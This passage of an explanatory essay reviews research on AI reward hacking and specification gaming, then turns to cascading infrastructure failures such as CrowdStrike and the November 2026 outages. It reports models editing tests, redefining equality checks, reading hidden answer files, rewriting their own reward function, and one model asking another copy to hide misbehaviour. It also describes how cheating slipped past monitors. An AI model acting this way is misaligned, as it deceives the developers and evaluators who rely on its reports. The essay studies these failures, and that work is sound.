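In that result the optimisation is wasted, but people end up roughly where they began. This is a much milder failure than the blackout or the ruined city, despite the word "catastrophic" in the title. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, and that heavy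 tails favour harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds an extreme case in which the expected value of the true goal falls without limit.

To know how much optimisation is safe, a developer therefore needs to know how large the rarest errors can be. Ordinary tests will probably miss these errors, but a strong optimiser searches for the outputs where the error is largest.

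## Experiments that vary the capability of the system

The theorems describe agents that pursue an objective perfectly or nearly so. Experimenters can get closer to how developers work by keeping a flawed objective fixed, gradually making the system more capable, and recording what happens to the outcomes people wanted.

A more capable system might exploit its objective more often, do more damage each time, or be harder to catch. These are separate questions, since an owner may worry less about an assistant that cheats openly every day than about one that cheats once a year and hides it. All the experiments described here took place in simulations or tests, so none measured real-world harm.

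### Nine flawed objectives

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs by reinforcement learning on four simulated tasks. These were driving a few cars among human drivers on a motorway, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak in a city modelled on Austin, Texas. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy objectives across these tasks, trained programs on each, and scored the results on both the proxy and the true objective.

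The researchers raised capability mainly by enlarging the neural network, which increased its count of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control over a car's acceleration, and better information about who was infected.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
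| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Omits political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth flying too little weight | No | No |
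| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, the program's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, a change Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

The clearest example is the motorway program that maximised average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge from the ramp, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. To see why this scores well, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 might travel at 20 metres per second. If it never merges, the other 20 might travel at 25, which raises the average over all 21 cars to 23.8, although the driver on the ramp never reaches their destination. Anyone who had tested only the smaller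 networks would have thought average speed was a good objective.

The count of five makes the results look a little worse than they are, because two of the cases are easier to defend than the three traffic cases. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because Pan and colleagues had included the political downside of restricting people before many were visibly ill. The larger insulin program reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true objective was the patient's expected costs. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger program.

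A flawed proxy can also be harmless. In the game Riverraid, for example, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the true objective. Larger networks flew better, shot less and survived longer. This took them past more checkpoints, which earn points, so they did better on both measures. Some of the programs still found a loophole, a bug that froze the plane at the start while the game ran on.

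The result can also depend on how capability increases. With the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth flying, enlarging the network did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy score hardly changed.

The bad proxies would have been hard to spot in advance because most of them correlated positively with the true reward, even in trained networks that exploited the difference between the two. Only average speed correlated negatively with its true objective.

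### Optimising against a learned reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as a proxy for quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimize a language model against this score before the answers get worse.

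Human judgments were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true objective. They used preference labels from the gold model to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

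They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original ones. The gold score *R*, starting from zero, followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

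Here α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors take over later. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 24 million would raise *d* to 4 and erase the gain. A better proxy with β = 0.125 would double both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

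They also compared language models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. If competence makes exploitation worse, the larger model should have found the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger model wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked almost as far from its starting point as the smaller model's did, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

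This only partly supports the argument. Pan and colleagues' networks began with no skills, so their size limited how well they could learn to raise the proxy. Gao and colleagues' models could already write, and the comparison held the amount of optimisation equal. In that experiment, the harm came from optimising the proxy more, and the more able model did no more harm at the same amount of optimisation. However, the experiment compared only two model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

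The usual penalty on KL divergence did not help much either. It had about the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

Later work suggests that the quality of the grader matters at least as much as the size of the model being graded. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a larger, 70-billion-parameter gold model and finds that performance grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of human comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation doesn't improve performance without more comparisons. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

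Size alone doesn't make a grader reliable either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the grader. The models scored the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. The models came from different families, so they differed in more than size.

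Smaller language models can even exploit their training objective more crudely than larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for training methods that use no separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

### Tests that only cheating can pass

Pan, Gao and their colleagues studied what happens while a system is being optimized for a flawed objective. Most recent studies instead give a finished language model a task with a flawed test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats these as different problems, though the first may cause the second. In one of its settings, a model meets a sales quota by logging an invalid sale.

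In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2, while the test passed only if it returned 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. A model could pass only by breaking these rules, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

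GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks that involved repairing real software and in which a test had one wrong expected value. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. When the tests contradicted one another, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Rates were much lower on short programming puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of those with one wrong value.

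Zhong and colleagues concluded that stronger models generally cheat more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated most often, but the newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The models also differed in their training as well as their ability, whereas Pan and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same network.

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the software repairs, giving models a way to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. With effects this large, ranking models by how often they cheat under one prompt gives only weak evidence about the effect of capability.

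Some passes may also not be cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model faced with an obvious contradiction may treat the task as broken and openly repair it. The model has then failed to follow the instructions, but without deceiving anyone.

### Newer models that cheat less

By 2026, researchers could compare several generations from the same developer. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined attempts that had already passed five existing tests. They called a pass a violation only if the record showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that this could have affected its grade. Their largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software:

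| Developer | Earlier model | Next model compared | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The percentages are shares of passed tasks with at least one violation. The results up to the middle column seem to support the argument strongly, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without a violation, while the reverse happened only once. But the newer models in the last column cheated far less.

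In most of the violations, agents looked up the correct solution in the record of past changes to the software. Luo and colleagues did not ensure that this record and the internet were equally accessible in every comparison, so they don't attribute the recent fall in the violation rate to better-behaved models. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but this explains little of the fall, because Fable 5's violation rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that both passed.

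Phan and colleagues provide a useful check on GPT-6 Astra's 0%. They tested nine agents on ten kinds of work and left an opportunity to cheat in most of them. In one task, the agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while a file in a nearby folder held the coordinates. The researchers counted trying to read the file as cheating, but not merely noticing it.

GPT-6 Astra again cheated in 0% of software engineering attempts, but it cheated in 90% of attempts at mathematical research and in every attempt at tedious calculation. Its overall rate was 47%. Fable 5.1 cheated in only 10% of software engineering attempts but in every attempt at professional office work. A developer may have blocked one familiar way of cheating without changing the agent's general tendency to cheat, although the software tasks may also have offered these agents fewer opportunities.

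Overall cheating rates in *CheatBench* ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Phan and colleagues also found that earlier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less even when they found an opportunity. Newer models therefore seem more inclined to cheat on these tasks, although Opus 5.5 shows that a current model needn't have a high rate.

One case bears on whether a system acts on what it understands. Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein in a test of its abilities and had found where a colleague's submitted designs were stored. After seven of its own designs had failed, it wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but in its next action it opened the file. This is a single example, but it fits the reply to Loosemore better than it fits his theory.

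Other evidence favours the more capable models. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, and a hidden test would require both at once. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was smaller for stronger models.

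This measure does not distinguish gaming from inability. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly gaming. However, an honest but weak programmer could also produce a broken program by getting each feature to work and failing to make them work together. A broken program is bad for users whatever the cause, and stronger models produced fewer of them.

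The gap also grew with the size of the task. In the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length, though with a lot of scatter. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested cheated more in harder games. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on easier tasks, but honest work could never pass their tests, so those tasks were mainly easier to cheat on.

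If models often cheat because they couldn't do the task honestly, a more capable model should cheat less on any given task. But people will give it harder tasks, so its overall rate of cheating could stay the same or rise. A test with a fixed set of tasks wouldn't show this.

Making a model larger does not reliably stop it from exploiting flaws in its score either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models in small grid-based games whose scores left out something the designers wanted. Models with up to 14 billion parameters still exploited these omissions, despite changes to the prompts and the training method.

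### When cheating obscures capability

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also spoiled an attempt to measure its capability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

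In METR's software tasks, Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests. The estimate of its ability depended on how METR treated these attempts:

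| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, relying partly on other test results from OpenAI.

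Testing whether capability increases cheating requires a measure of capability that cheating doesn't affect. Here, the highest estimate of capability is at least 24 times the lowest, depending on how cheating is scored. If cheating counts as success, the models that cheat most look more capable, so capability and cheating seem to rise together partly because of the scoring. Counting it as failure makes a capable model that takes shortcuts look weaker than it is. Discarding the attempts that involve cheating leaves too little information about the longest tasks. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by varying network size directly.

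### Systematic and random errors

The argument assumes that a competent system pursues its flawed objective consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of language models look like that. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the error in the average answer, and *variance* is how much the answers scatter around that average. The airport assistant's error is bias if it reports a fake gas leak on every trip, and mostly variance if it books the wrong terminal one day and the wrong date the next. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the variance divided by the total error.

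The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among answers to the same question, those that followed longer reasoning were more incoherent but about as accurate, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

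The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more coherent errors on easy questions but tended to make less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a goal. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

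A larger model can be "more incoherent" without making more random errors, because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose that a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large model has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15. Incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though the variance falls from 40 to 15 and the total error from 100 to 20.

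These results are good evidence that capable models, at least those from 2025, do not all relentlessly pursue one wrong goal. They are not evidence against the premise about flawed objectives, because Hägele and colleagues believed that the objectives in their tasks had no significant flaws. They point out that if the error from variance and imperfect training shrinks as models improve, mistakes in the objective will account for most of the error that remains. They therefore want more research on reward hacking.

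Random errors can also be serious, and Hägele and colleagues compare them to industrial accidents. Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't do this with an action it has already taken, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

### Severity and the difficulty of noticing

Most studies of language models measure how often models cheat, not how severe the cheating is. ImpossibleBench and CheatBench record whether a model cheated, and Luo and colleagues record whether a pass involved cheating. Reading another candidate's short story therefore counts the same as breaking into a grader's computer would. Pan and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues, come closer to measuring severity because they recorded how far the true reward fell. But their units are points in a simulation or on a reward model's scale, which nobody can convert into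 money or injuries.

A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues tested whether small exploits lead to serious ones. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in less than 1% of attempts, and that further training did not eliminate the behaviour. It also warns that ordinary training may never produce such a sequence of tasks. Because the experiment varied the tasks the models had trained on rather than their capability, it shows that escalation can happen but not that capability drives it.

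To see how hard bad programs are to notice, Pan and colleagues tested three simple detectors that compared a program's behaviour with that of a smaller network a person had approved. A detector that guessed at random would rank a bad program as more suspicious than a good one 50% of the time. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and one scored 45% on the COVID program.

Zhong and colleagues used language models to monitor for cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short puzzles. On the software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50%, and the more capable Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had instructions to stop relying on outdated setting names, but the test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and described this as "backward compatibility", which led the monitor to miss the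 cheating.

These results show that people can miss cheating in complicated work, and that a better monitor catches more of it. They don't establish whether cheating gets harder to detect as the cheating model improves. An experiment to test that would have to keep the monitor and the tasks the same and change only the model being watched.

METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI could catch cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. In one incident that OpenAI reported, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But METR added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because training might have taught that model to evade detection. METR thinks that outside evaluators can't use ordinary pre-release tests to tell good behaviour from successful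 concealment, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

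## What connection to networks and infrastructure adds

The programs in those experiments could ruin a simulation or a test score, but little else. Russell worried about a system connected to "most of our infrastructure", where the same flaw could do far more damage. Accidents that involve no AI help show how much of that damage would come from the connection alone. A worm, a data file or a router can do almost nothing on its own, so when one of them disrupts a whole country, most of the harm must come from the network around it.

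### Four effects of connection

A connection gives a system information. The airport assistant can't report a fake gas leak until it has looked up which road to close and whom to call. A self-copying program that spread across the Internet in 1988 read files on each computer it entered that listed other machines its users trusted, and it tried those machines next.

A connection also lets a system act at a distance. In December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and used them to remotely open circuit breakers in dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

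A program can run in many places at once, and every copy has the same flaws. A navigation program can jam a quiet street only because thousands of drivers use it, so the street stays jammed if one driver switches it off.

Finally, connection can make systems depend on one another, so a fault in one can affect things that system could never control. When JPMorgan Chase had a computer failure in November 2026, Bank of America customers had trouble with some payments, though Bank of America's own systems were working.

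Dependence on a system is the hardest of these effects to limit. A developer can restrict what the system can read and do, following Narayanan and Kapoor's rule of least privilege, and can cap the number of copies. But the system's owner often doesn't know who relies on it, or what those people would do if it stopped.

### A worm and a security update

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the 1988 program, now known as the Morris worm, on 2 November. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate that computer security was poor, and he meant the worm to use so little computing time that it wouldn't interfere with normal work. The worm checked whether each computer it reached was already running a copy, and normally copied itself only if there was none. Morris feared that defenders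 would set their machines to report a copy falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh such report.

Morris had underestimated how often copies of the worm would check whether a computer was already infected. One in seven checks on an infected computer led to another copy anyway, so a computer checked 70 times an hour would gain ten extra copies an hour, each using processing time and looking for more machines. Computers at universities, military sites and research centres slowed to a halt or crashed. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of 60,000 machines, but Morris's friend Paul Graham later wrote that someone had guessed both the size of the Internet and the share infected.

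Another friend sent instructions for killing the worm, but the worm had clogged the route, so the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at several universities worked out fixes within about a day. The one-in-seven rule was a small misjudgment that would have had no effect on a single isolated computer.

The security company CrowdStrike could reach its customers' computers without a self-copying program, because the customers had already installed its software. This software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike regularly sends it new data about what to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a file that told Falcon to check a 21st input, but the surrounding code supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, explains that earlier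 files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so nobody had noticed it was missing.

Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. The crashes did disproportionate damage because the customers who buy this protection include airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing each time they started, so they could not download the replacement and staff had to delete the file by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July. Wiener's concern about time fits this case well, although the main problem was how much slower the repair was than the mistake, rather than software acting too fast to understand.

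### Three failures in November 2026

Between 12 and 16 November 2026, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase each had a failure that spread well beyond the part that first went wrong.

Requests to Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services pass through a gateway, a large group of servers that directs them onwards. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage of 12 November to a hidden software defect that made these servers stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the gateway that also served email, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft's first explanation, quoted in CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026), was less complete and attributed the outage to an "earlier network capacity upgrade".

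A fix written specially for the gateway had introduced the defect in July, and the faulty code had been running worldwide for more than three months. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna says in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* that load tests missed the defect because they focused on weaker machines. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processing cores.

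When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's systems sent its users to healthy servers. This normally keeps the service running, but this time the extra work made the healthy servers more likely to hit the same defect. With nearly 14% of servers down, each of the others already had about 16% more work than usual. With 80% down, each would have had five times its normal work. The failure reached more than 80% of the servers in under two hours. Barriers between regions should have contained it, but they failed too. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* gives the cause only as "a separate issue".

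Repair was slow for a similar reason. Each server that engineers restarted met a backlog of requests and stopped again, and Microsoft's tools for undoing changes worked best on recent ones. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, about 36 hours after it began, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that no email was lost, but Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quotes a Neowin article that found in the final report that some messages never reached their recipients.

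The FAA's trouble began while its contractor L3Harris was replacing old routers, the devices that direct traffic between parts of a network. The work covered the telecommunications network that links air traffic controllers to radio and radar sites. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary findings that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. On 13 November a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was trying to connect a new router to a fibre-optic line and didn't know the line had a fault. He eventually forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. The flood then spread across the network.

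MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the flood reached 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That would be a light load for most modern websites, but the older equipment became unstable, and the problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern Time. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the stop. Total cancellations eventually passed 18,000, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).

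In its own statement, L3Harris (2026) placed the emphasis differently, blaming an incompatibility between two types of router that a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. The two accounts may both be right, since a forced installation could have exposed the incompatibility. The owner of the company that made the new router said early on that the device was "functioning exactly as intended". If that is also true, a correctly working router brought down the network.

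JPMorgan's failure, on 16 November, was the mildest. The bank blamed a software bug in its own hardware systems (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). An FBI official traced the trouble to software the bank had released that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Other banks' customers had delays only when dealing with Chase, and transactions were posting normally by evening.

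### The search for a hidden cause

Three failures so close together made many people suspect a single cause. More failures followed on 17 November, at Apple and on an internal National Security Agency network. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) describes earlier social media posts warning that hackers would empty bank accounts that day and shut down the Internet for three months. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes a Republican senator who said that if it was all a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. It also reports worries about rogue AI agents.

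No published evidence links the failures to a superintelligence or any other AI system. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as causes. Bedford said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). JPMorgan denied that its problem was "cyber-related".

An organisation has reasons to deny an attack, so these statements would be weak evidence on their own. The repairs are better evidence. The FAA's network became stable once L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and a second site in Texas that had a recently replaced router, and Microsoft's gateway recovered as engineers restored the code to its state before July. Both results are what we would expect if the official explanations were correct. JPMorgan has published much less detail, so its account depends more on trust.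 People also feared a cyberattack when the FAA halted flights in 2023, but the FAA later found that contract workers had deleted some files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

AI may have played an indirect part in the wider run of failures. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) summarises a Guardian report in which security specialists said that AI models now find software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. Rushed maintenance is then more likely to break something. This is a plausible explanation for some outages, but it doesn't fit the FAA's, which began when a telephone-era copper line was replaced, and nobody has shown that it fits the other two.

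### Why dependence makes failures spread

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He thought that serious accidents were unavoidable in systems that were both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow a fixed order, and people can't delay or replace them.

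Complexity makes the first small failures hard to understand, and tight coupling leaves no time to work them out. Microsoft's engineers had both problems during the outage. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and one executive called the response a "fog of war".

Perrow also argued that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. His examples included a reactor near Detroit that partly melted in 1966 after a piece of metal, added for safety, broke loose and blocked the coolant. Microsoft's automatic rerouting and the FAA's backup line were also safeguards that contributed to failures. The backup line carried the flood of signals it was meant to help the network survive.

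Some connections are loose. A payment can usually wait until the evening, so JPMorgan's failure inconvenienced other banks without stopping them. Designers can also loosen a connection on purpose, as the Chicago exchange did with the five-second pause that ended the worst of the Flash Crash.

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini disputed Perrow's pessimism in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). They studied organisations, including US air traffic control, that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. The ground stop supports their view better than Perrow's. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and controllers brought them down safely using the radio and radar links that still worked, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA could protect passengers by suspending service because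 a parked aircraft is safe, but a hospital or a power grid has no equally safe state to fall back on.

Shared software creates another kind of dependence. The CrowdStrike file could stop an airline in Atlanta and an unconnected hospital in London on the same morning. A backup that runs the same software as the main system offers less protection than it seems to. If two computers each fail on one day in 1,000, independently, both will be down on one day in a million. If all their failures come from a shared program, both will be down on one day in 1,000, so the second computer adds no protection.

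### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev, Roni Parshani and colleagues calculated how the damage from a failure changes when two networks depend on each other. Their example was the September 2003 blackout that cut power to most of Italy. In their account, power stations shut down, communication equipment lost power, and the loss of communication then caused more power stations to fail.

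Their model has a power network and a communication network with equally many nodes. Each power node needs one particular communication node, which in turn needs that power node. A node works only if its partner works and it still has a path to the main connected part of its own network. The failure then proceeds as follows:

1. Some power nodes fail at random.
2. Their partners in the communication network fail too.
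3. These losses cut other communication nodes off from the main part of their network, and the stranded nodes stop working.
4. The power nodes that relied on the stranded nodes fail, which breaks up the power network further.
5. The damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

For random networks, the end result follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the share of power nodes that survive the first step, *k* the average number of links per node, and *P* the share of nodes still working at the end. In a power network that depends on nothing else,

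*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

The term e^(−*kP*) is the chance that a node has no link to the main working part. With two networks, a node and its partner must both have such a link, so the bracket appears twice:

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

With an average of four links per node, the formulas give these results for very large networks:

| Power nodes that survive the first step | Still working at the end, one network alone | Still working at the end, two interdependent networks |
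|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and doesn't disappear until three-quarters of its nodes have failed. The interdependent pair looks almost as sturdy at first, but one further percentage point of damage takes it from 37% to nothing. An operator who had watched it survive several moderate failures would have little reason to expect this. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that networks with a few well-connected hubs, which resist random failures well on their own, become more fragile than others when they depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a partner with hardly any links.

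The model is severe because it assumes that every node depends completely on one partner, that no node has a battery, and that nobody repairs anything. In another paper that year, Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the decline is gradual instead of sudden.

Mert Korkali, Jason Veneman and colleagues made a more serious objection in *Reducing cascading failure risk by increasing infrastructure network interdependence* (2017). Power lines usually trip because they are overloaded, which isn't how failures happen in the model, and communication helps operators relieve the overload. When they simulated both effects, connecting power and communication more closely made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. The calculation by Buldyrev and colleagues is therefore good evidence that dependence can produce a sudden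 collapse, but not a reliable guide to how close any real grid is to one.

### Keeping infrastructure off the Internet

In his 2013 essay *Resolved: the Internet Is No Place for Critical Infrastructure*, the security specialist Dan Geer argued that risk comes from dependence, and that dependence passes along a chain. Someone who has never used the Internet still depends on it if their bank does. As more people rely on a network, fewer keep the older ways of doing the same job, so its failure does more harm. Geer wanted society to preserve those older ways, including the people who refuse to give them up, because they limit the damage a failure can do.

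Geer's advice to keep alternatives has held up better than the title. The FAA's signals crossed a dedicated network that L3Harris owned, not the public Internet, and the failure still spread. Isolating a network from the Internet keeps out strangers, but it doesn't reduce dependence within the network. Geer's critics can also fairly object that isolation takes away the remote connections engineers use to notice faults early and repair them.

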